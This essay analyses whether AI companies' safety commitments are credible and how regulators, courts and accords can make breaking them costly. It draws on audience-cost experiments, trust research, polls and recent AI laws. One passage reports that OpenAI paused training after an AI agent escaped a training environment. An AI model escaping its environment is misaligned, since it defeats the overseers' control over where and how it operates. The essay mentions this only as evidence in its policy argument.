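Penalizing firms for broken promises also leads them to promise less. Karnofsky writes that he would have pushed for a far less ambitious policy in 2023 if he had known that people would treat later changes as dishonorable. Mowshowitz objects that this anger was the enforcement mechanism, and that Karnofsky is using it as a reason to stop making commitments. Both are right about the incentive, but outsiders benefit more from a smaller promise they can believe than from an ambitious one they can't. The tradeoff therefore seems worthwhile as long as firms still promise something.

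Habryka and Mowshowitz now object when Anthropic's employees call the new policy's terms "commitments". They prefer "intending". When a word can mean either "we will" or "we will unless we change our minds", outsiders can't tell how much to trust a promise that uses it.

Yudkowsky says that, as far as he can recall, AI companies have reneged every time on promises to do something safe and expensive later. He asked people to update and "not always be surprised in the same direction". His one partial exception is Demis Hassabis, who turned down higher offers for DeepMind and sold it to Google in return for an ethics board, a promise that Yudkowsky says Google then broke. Ruben Bloom, who works on LessWrong, describes the same pattern at Anthropic. He says its employees told him in 2022 not to worry because the company wouldn't push the frontier of AI capabilities. When it did, they pointed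 to the safety policy instead.

The complaint is logically sound. If people revise correctly, they should be surprised about as often by good news as by bad. Someone who gave each of four promises a 60% chance of surviving, and then saw all four fail, was either too trusting from the start or unlucky, since the chance of four independent failures would be about 3%. But the promises aren't independent, because the same race puts pressure on all of them, so a run of failures may show less about each firm's character than about how strong that pressure is.

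The record also has more exceptions than Yudkowsky allows. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections when its own rules required them, at moderate cost, and it kept its two limits on military use under a serious threat. Mowshowitz credits it for keeping the limits and suggests a narrower lesson, that a stand a lab takes now deserves more trust than a promise to take one later. He has also written that if Anthropic ever pauses for an extended period at an important cost to itself, he will say publicly that he was wrong. More critics should make commitments like this, because a firm has little reason to make sacrifices for people whose opinion of it couldn't improve.

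### How the public treats leaders who go back on their word

Bayes' rule shows how people should revise their trust, but what a firm loses by backing out of a commitment depends on how they actually revise it. The closest experiments come from the study of war.

Tomz (2007) in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* asked Americans to judge a president facing a foreign country that had invaded its neighbor. Some read that the president stayed out from the start, and others that he threatened to intervene and then didn't. Approval was 16 points lower for the president who backed down. Of those who disapproved, 72% complained that he had said one thing and done another. The penalty was larger when the president had escalated further before backing down, and it was especially large among politically active people.

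In *When Backing Down Is the Right Decision* (2012), Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz changed the story so that the president said new information had changed his mind. This explanation removed the penalty for backing down. Approval was 39% for the president who threatened and backed down, against 33% for one who never got involved, a difference too small to be statistically reliable.

*Backing Out or Backing In?* (Levy, McKoy and colleagues, 2015) combined these designs and added the opposite inconsistency, a president who promises to stay out of a war and then joins it. The researchers recruited 2,226 people online in 2014. The table shows the share who approved.

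| What the president did | No explanation | Cited new information | A consistent president with the same outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threatened force, then stayed out | 29% | 65% | 51% |
| Promised to stay out, then used force | 41% | 51% | 53% |

The penalty was 22 points for breaking a threat and 12 for breaking a promise of restraint. New information more than offset the first penalty and offset nearly all of the second.

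A promise not to release a dangerous model is a promise of restraint, so the smaller penalty is the more relevant one, but it may not be real. *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?* (2022) repeated the experiment in 2021 and again found a penalty for not carrying out a threat, but none for breaking a promise to stay out. Levy and colleagues suggest that people may have understood "we will stay out" as "we will stay out for now". Many people did not take Anthropic's promise as temporary, but a firm that wants room to change course could word its next promise so that people do.

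The effect of new information is even less encouraging. Participants in the experiment were told as fact that the president had received new information and that military experts agreed with him, whereas an AI firm gives its own explanation, which other experts may dispute. But if the public accepted firms' explanations as readily, an uncommitted firm could easily satisfy it, because any firm, sincere or not, can say it has learned something. An explanation should restore much trust only if an uncommitted firm would struggle to produce it, for instance because an independent reviewer has seen the evidence and agrees.

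Approval of a president is also not the same as trust in a company, and national honor may matter to people in ways that a company's reputation doesn't. The public can't vote out the leaders of Anthropic or OpenAI as it can a president. Partisan loyalty may matter less than one would guess, since Evers and colleagues (2019), in *Is There a Trump Effect?*, found that supporters of both American parties punished backing down about equally.

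People's views on the issue itself may matter more. Chaudoin (2012), in *Promises or Policies?*, used an experiment on trade agreements to test whether audiences care about consistency or about policy. People with firm views on trade reacted only weakly to a broken agreement, while those without them disliked it much more. If the same holds for AI, people who most want AI development to slow down or speed up will judge a revision by whether it serves that aim, and people with no strong view will mind the broken promise itself.

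### Mistakes of competence and of integrity

How far trust recovers also depends on what people think the breach reveals. In *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (Kim, Ferrin and colleagues, 2004), participants watched a video of an interview with an applicant for an accounting job who had been accused, in an earlier job, of filing a tax return that understated a client's income. In some versions the applicant had done this because they knew the tax rules poorly, and in others on purpose to please an important client. The applicant then either apologized or denied responsibility.

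Apologizing restored more trust when an applicant was accused of a failure of competence, and denial restored more when the accusation was about integrity. In a second study, participants also learned whether the accusation was true. Apologizing worked better if the applicant was guilty, and denial worked better if the applicant was innocent.

Likelihood ratios help explain the difference. If a competent accountant has a 20% chance of making a mistake and an incompetent one has a 40% chance, one mistake lowers our confidence that an accountant is competent from 60% to 43%. If an honest accountant has a 1% chance of falsifying a return on purpose and a dishonest one has a 20% chance, one falsified return lowers our confidence that the accountant is honest from 60% to 7%. An apology admits the act, so it loses the accountant little trust after a mistake but nearly all of it after a deliberate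 falsification.

Karnofsky attributes the 2026 change to competence, saying that Anthropic learned from design flaws. Habryka agrees that competence was part of it, since he thinks Anthropic badly overestimated what it could achieve in security, but he also thinks it broke a promise, which is a failure of integrity. Much of the dispute over what employees had said is about whether the failure was one of competence or integrity.

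The study applies only partly to companies. Its participants judged one stranger over a single act, whereas a company has many employees who may have understood the same policy differently. It also measured how well a response worked, not whether it should have worked. A cynical firm that read these results would deny every failure of integrity, so outsiders should give a denial no weight until they have compared it with the record. The public record on Anthropic is unusually good because the old versions of its policy and many of its employees' comments are still available.

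### What polls add

Most of the US public has little trust in AI firms to lose. The Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reported that 59% of American adults and 55% of the AI experts it surveyed had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Similarly, 62% of the public had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively.

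Trust may be recovering from a low level. In surveys by Bentley University and Gallup, the share of Americans who trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly rose from 21% in 2023 to 31% in 2025. But the question covers every business that uses AI, including banks and shops, so the rise is weak evidence about trust in the few firms that build the most capable models.

All of these surveys were done before Anthropic's revision, so they can't measure its effect on the company's reputation. Their questions were about companies in general, and a person can distrust the industry while trusting one firm in it. The percentages are also shares of respondents, so a poll in which 59% lack confidence doesn't mean that the average person gives AI firms a 41% chance of behaving well.

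A broken promise reduces trust less among people who had little to begin with. After an open revision with a likelihood ratio of 0.5, someone who gives a firm a 10% chance of being committed should drop to about 5%, while someone at 60% should drop to about 43%. A firm therefore has the most trust to lose among the people who believed it, such as its own recruits and the regulators who relied on its policy. If those people become as skeptical as the general public, the next firm that weakens a promise will lose less trust.

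## What regulators can do to make commitments cost more

When reputational damage is too weak a penalty for breaking a commitment, regulators can add penalties that don't depend on how people react. They can also write the commitment themselves and see which firms accept it.

### Offering firms a choice of terms

In screening, the counterpart of signaling, the side that lacks information moves first by offering a choice of terms, and it learns from what the other side picks. The standard example comes from Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz's *Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets* (1976). An insurer that can't tell careful customers from careless ones can offer full coverage at a high price and partial coverage at a low one. Careful customers choose partial coverage because they expect few accidents, while careless ones pay more for full coverage.

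Suppose a regulator reviews every major model release, and the delays cost a firm 10 a year. The regulator also offers a lighter review that costs 2. To get it, a firm must promise not to release any model that fails an independent test, and it can't withdraw the promise without the regulator's consent. The promise costs a committed firm 3, because the firm would have held back most of those models anyway, but it costs an uncommitted firm 12.

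| | Full review | Lighter review with the promise |
|---|---|---|
| Committed firm | 10 | 2 + 3 = 5 |
| Uncommitted firm | 10 | 2 + 12 = 14 |

The committed firm takes the offer and the uncommitted firm doesn't. For this to happen, the saving from lighter review, which is 8 here, has to be more than the promise costs the committed firm and less than it costs the uncommitted one. This is the separating condition again, with the regulator choosing what a firm gains.

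The consent rule is the main thing that keeps an uncommitted firm from choosing the lighter review. If a firm could cancel the promise by publishing a new document, an uncommitted firm would expect to keep it only while doing so cost little. The promise might then cost that firm 4, for a total of 6, and it would choose the lighter review as well.

A harsher default review can also make the offer too attractive. If full review cost 20, the saving would be 18 and both types would accept, so the regulator would be giving lighter review to a firm it had no reason to trust. Conversely, if a badly designed test failed so many harmless models that the promise cost even a committed firm 9, neither type would accept.

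Regulators can screen AI firms by relaxing a requirement for those that make a commitment, but American regulators have few such requirements to relax. No federal statute requires a firm to get approval before releasing a model, so officials can't offer faster approval in exchange for a commitment.

### What the new AI laws add

The California Legislature's *SB 53*, in force since January 2026, mainly makes it easier to notice when a firm breaks or weakens a promise. It requires developers of the most capable models, if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million, to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. If they materially change the framework, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. They must also send the state their assessments of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California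 Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The law also extends whistleblower protections, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

In the earlier example, a firm that backed out of a promise to test models would gain 4 and lose 3.25 if outsiders had a 25% chance of noticing. If the law raised that chance to 95%, the firm would lose 0.95 × 5 + 2 = 6.75, so it would keep its promise.

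The fine adds much less. Legislators cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic takes in $1 million in revenue about every eight minutes. The state can seek a fine when a developer doesn't follow its own framework or makes a materially false statement about complying with it, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

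A law that punishes firms for breaking their own rules also gives them a reason to write weaker ones. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic has published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal duties. The duty to explain changes applies to that document, so it probably doesn't cover the Responsible Scaling Policy, where Anthropic made its more ambitious promises. The ban on false statements about catastrophic risk is broader and should cover both documents.

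SB 53 lets developers redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, according to the law firm ZwillGen. It also doesn't require outside audits or a "kill switch", which Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* lists among the features of earlier proposals.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also requires published frameworks. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and that fines reach $1 million for a first violation. Quick reports make it harder for a firm to rewrite a rule before anyone learns what prompted the change. Like SB 53, though, the act lets firms write their own rules.

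Illinois will require yearly independent audits of large developers starting in 2028 under SB 315, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes as the first state law to do so. An auditor could check promises that outsiders can't, such as OpenAI's pledge to spend 20% of its computing power on safety research. But an auditor can't make a vague promise precise, and would have had to ask OpenAI what the 20% was a share of. If developers choose and pay their auditors, as companies do for financial audits, the auditors will have a reason to be lenient.

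The European Union can impose much larger fines. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. At Anthropic's third-quarter revenue pace, 3% would be about $2 billion. A percentage also addresses the power shift problem better than California's fixed maximum does.

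Firms can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing its code of practice. The code's safety chapter requires them to write a framework, log how and why each version changed, and give regulators the text. They also promise not to go ahead with a model whose risks are unacceptable under criteria they set in advance. The public sees much less of this than regulators do.

The code resembles a screening offer because the Commission promises signatories a lighter administrative burden. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed, Meta refused, and xAI accepted only the safety chapter. But the Act's duties apply whether or not a firm signs, so Meta avoided few obligations by refusing. Its refusal is therefore weak evidence of how much profit it would give up for safety.

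### Older laws that reach broken promises

Charity law has done more than any AI statute to make it harder for firms to back out of commitments. It let two attorneys general stop OpenAI from ending its nonprofit's control and, as Cozen O'Connor's *CA and DE AGs Secure Safety and Oversight Commitments* notes, obtain advance notice of major governance changes. But it covers only charitable assets. Anthropic and xAI never had a charitable parent, so officials couldn't have used it to keep Anthropic's promise to pause or xAI's benefit charter in place. It may also discourage founders from starting as a charity, the strongest kind of promise, because they can see that OpenAI's charitable origins brought it closer supervision than its rivals face.

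Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in a public offering can sue if the registration statement contained a material falsehood or omission, without proving that the company meant to deceive them. Anthropic sold about $94 billion of shares in November 2026. If a false statement about its safety rules caused a 10% loss, buyers could claim roughly $9 billion, more than 9,000 times California's maximum fine. Liability on this scale may help explain why Anthropic revised its disclosures about accelerating research twice in the two weeks after it filed.

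The protection covers only investors, though, and a company can largely avoid liability by warning them that it may change its safety policy at any time. A broken promise counts as false only if the company never meant to keep it. Courts also tend to dismiss vague claims, such as "we put safety first", as sales talk. Federal securities regulators have had easier cases, as in 2024, when two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid $400,000 between them for claiming to use AI in ways they didn't.

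Privacy policies are a closer precedent in consumer-deception law. Many websites published them voluntarily, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treated breaking them as deception. In 2004 it settled a case against Gateway Learning, which sold the reading program Hooked on Phonics. The company had rented out customers' details despite promising not to, then rewrote its policy and applied the new version to people who had signed up under the old one. It gave up the $4,608 it had earned from the rentals. A first offense usually brings an order against further deception, and the serious penalty comes for violating that order. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion over breaches of a 2012 order.

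Safety promises fit this law less well. The FTC would have to show that a claim was likely to mislead customers about something that mattered to them, and many of the people a dangerous model could hurt aren't customers. The federal government is also using the law to limit state regulation of AI. Gibson Dunn's *President Trump’s Latest Executive Order on AI Seeks to Preempt State Laws* explains that the order tells the FTC to set out how the ban on deception overrides state laws that require changes to AI models' truthful outputs.

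States can also use older laws, as California did when it sued OpenAI under two of them in November. The state asked for an injunction, which could change how OpenAI tests its models, whereas the penalty for a developer under SB 53 is a fine.

### A voluntary accord with dates

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence will test whether voluntary terms work better with deadlines. President Trump and representatives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on September 29, 2026. "Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers: internal controls on models' capabilities and behavior, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent outside auditor, and an independent board committee that hears from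 all of them.

The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding. Basu (2026) summed up part of its terms as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

The deadlines were announced on December 3. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to form the team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31. Minimum standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027. The White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* says only that the companies "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by that day. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

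Hiring an auditor costs these companies very little. If 98% of committed firms and 90% of uncommitted ones would meet the December deadline, outsiders who are 60% confident that a firm is committed should become 62% confident when it meets the deadline and 23% confident when it misses. The deadline is therefore useful mainly for catching firms that won't do even this much.

Outsiders will learn more from the auditors' contracts than from the hiring itself. They should check whether an auditor can examine unreleased models, publish without the company's approval, and keep its job after a critical report. METR's critical review of Anthropic in October became public only because the company chose not to use its veto.

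The accord has no penalty for missing a date, and the administration is not well placed to complain about lateness. Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) lists several deadlines the administration has missed, including one for a Commerce Department evaluation of state AI laws.

### Joint limits and antitrust law

Firms blame their rivals when they weaken a commitment, so a commitment that also bound the rivals would remove that excuse. On November 30, Altman and Brockman proposed in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that AI companies agree on limits to how capable their systems may become relative to people. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the post doesn't specify where the first limit would be, who would check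 compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

The lack of a penalty matters most. In the earlier example of two rivals, committed firms would wait if they trusted each other, but an uncommitted firm could gain up to 4 by releasing its model, so it would take a penalty above 4 to hold it back.

According to the post, OpenAI also paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped a training environment. This is better evidence than a proposal because OpenAI has already carried out the pause. But it was also dealing with the consequences of the Hugging Face attack, so an uncommitted firm might have paused too.

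OpenAI wants to base the limits partly on perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's scores and acknowledged that they give competitors a clearer picture of where it stands (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with his company's curve on December 4. The exchange is a small costly signal because both companies gave away information that rivals could use.

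Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, doubts that the score alone is enough to base a limit on. The score measures a model before reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches it to solve problems and write code. A limit based only on the score would miss much of what makes models capable, would be easy to game, and would push companies to do more reinforcement learning.

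In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates that capability rose about half as fast among open-weight models with the same perplexity as it did at the open-weight frontier. The plausible range is 35% to 75% of the frontier rate. If the leading companies' models behave the same way, which Ivanov is unsure of, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the pace of progress.

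A joint limit might also be illegal. American antitrust law forbids competitors to agree to restrict what they sell, and private plaintiffs who win can collect three times their losses. On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming, according to the Associated Press, that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. A signed limit would give plaintiffs a stronger case because it would be an actual agreement, while similar public statements are only weak evidence of one.

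Safety is also a poor defense in antitrust cases. The National Society of Professional Engineers forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the society and left it to Congress to decide whether competition was too dangerous.

Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to cover safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one. When the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about a waiver in November, most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Their caution makes sense, because companies allowed to agree on how fast to improve their products might also agree on prices.

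The Justice Department already reviews proposed plans and states whether it intends to sue. Its answer doesn't bind private plaintiffs, so the subscribers could still sue. Competitors may lawfully lobby together for a law that limits them all. They can also adopt the same limit separately, which is how Kaplan describes Pachocki's idea. Acting separately is legally safer, but it leaves each company free to drop the limit on its own.

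### A graded response to a weakened commitment

Officials need a response between ignoring a weakened commitment and punishing every change. It should burden firms heavily for bad revisions but only lightly for good ones. The table shows one version, in which a firm that satisfies the first three steps never reaches the last two.

| Step | What the firm must do | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Announce the change well before it takes effect | Officials stop relying on the commitment at once |
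| Reasons | Publish the evidence that led to the change | Outside review |
| Replacement | Add a safeguard of equal strength against the same danger | Outside review |
| Outside review | Show the evidence to a reviewer it didn't choose, who publishes a finding | Officials stop relying on the commitment |
| No further reliance | Meet the requirements for firms that never made the promise | Ordinary legal penalties |

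A replacement commitment is as strong as the original if it would stop the same releases. Anthropic gave detailed reasons for its February 2026 revision but held no public notice period, and its new Risk Reports describe a danger without requiring the company to stop. Under these rules, officials would have immediately stopped relying on the promise to pause. With notice, the change would have gone to a reviewer, who could have tested the company's argument about its rivals.

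The last step penalizes a firm only if officials gave it something in return for its promise. In the screening example, a firm that lost the lighter review would pay 8 more every year. Nobody seems to have given xAI anything for its benefit charter, so officials would have had nothing to take back when xAI dropped it.

### Binding law and rules that age

Some critics think that no voluntary promise will hold. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, argue that market incentives co-opted both companies after their founders had promised to be different. They want the government to turn the companies into public agencies if the companies' finances collapse. The histories of OpenAI's nonprofit and Anthropic's promise to pause give the critics some support.

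But laws weaken under pressure too, as the smaller fine in SB 53 shows. OpenAI's June 2026 proposal would write recent state laws into federal law and then bar states from regulating. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that this bar could take effect before the necessary tests and auditors exist, leaving no working rules. Under the proposal, a federal agency would evaluate models before release but couldn't block them, and a developer could release a model if the agency missed its deadline.

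Eight days later, Anthropic proposed a stronger measure, a testing system that would let the government block or reverse a release. A firm that asks for such a law is offering to be bound by it along with its rivals. But an uncommitted firm can safely support a law it expects to fail, so the offer is good evidence of commitment only if the firm keeps supporting a specific bill once it is likely to pass.

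The case against fixed rules is that legislators would be guessing. The Institute says there is no agreed way to measure loss of control over AI, or AI that improves itself. A number written into a statute would also become outdated quickly. If Ivanov's estimate applies to the leading companies, models could stay under the same perplexity limit and still improve about half as fast as before.

These are good reasons to keep technical thresholds out of statutes, but not to let firms decide when to change them. A statute can name who decides, what a firm must publish and what it loses by disobeying, while an agency updates the thresholds every year. But the agency could then loosen them as easily as a firm can, especially under a government that wants faster releases, so it should have to give notice, publish its reasons and accept outside review.
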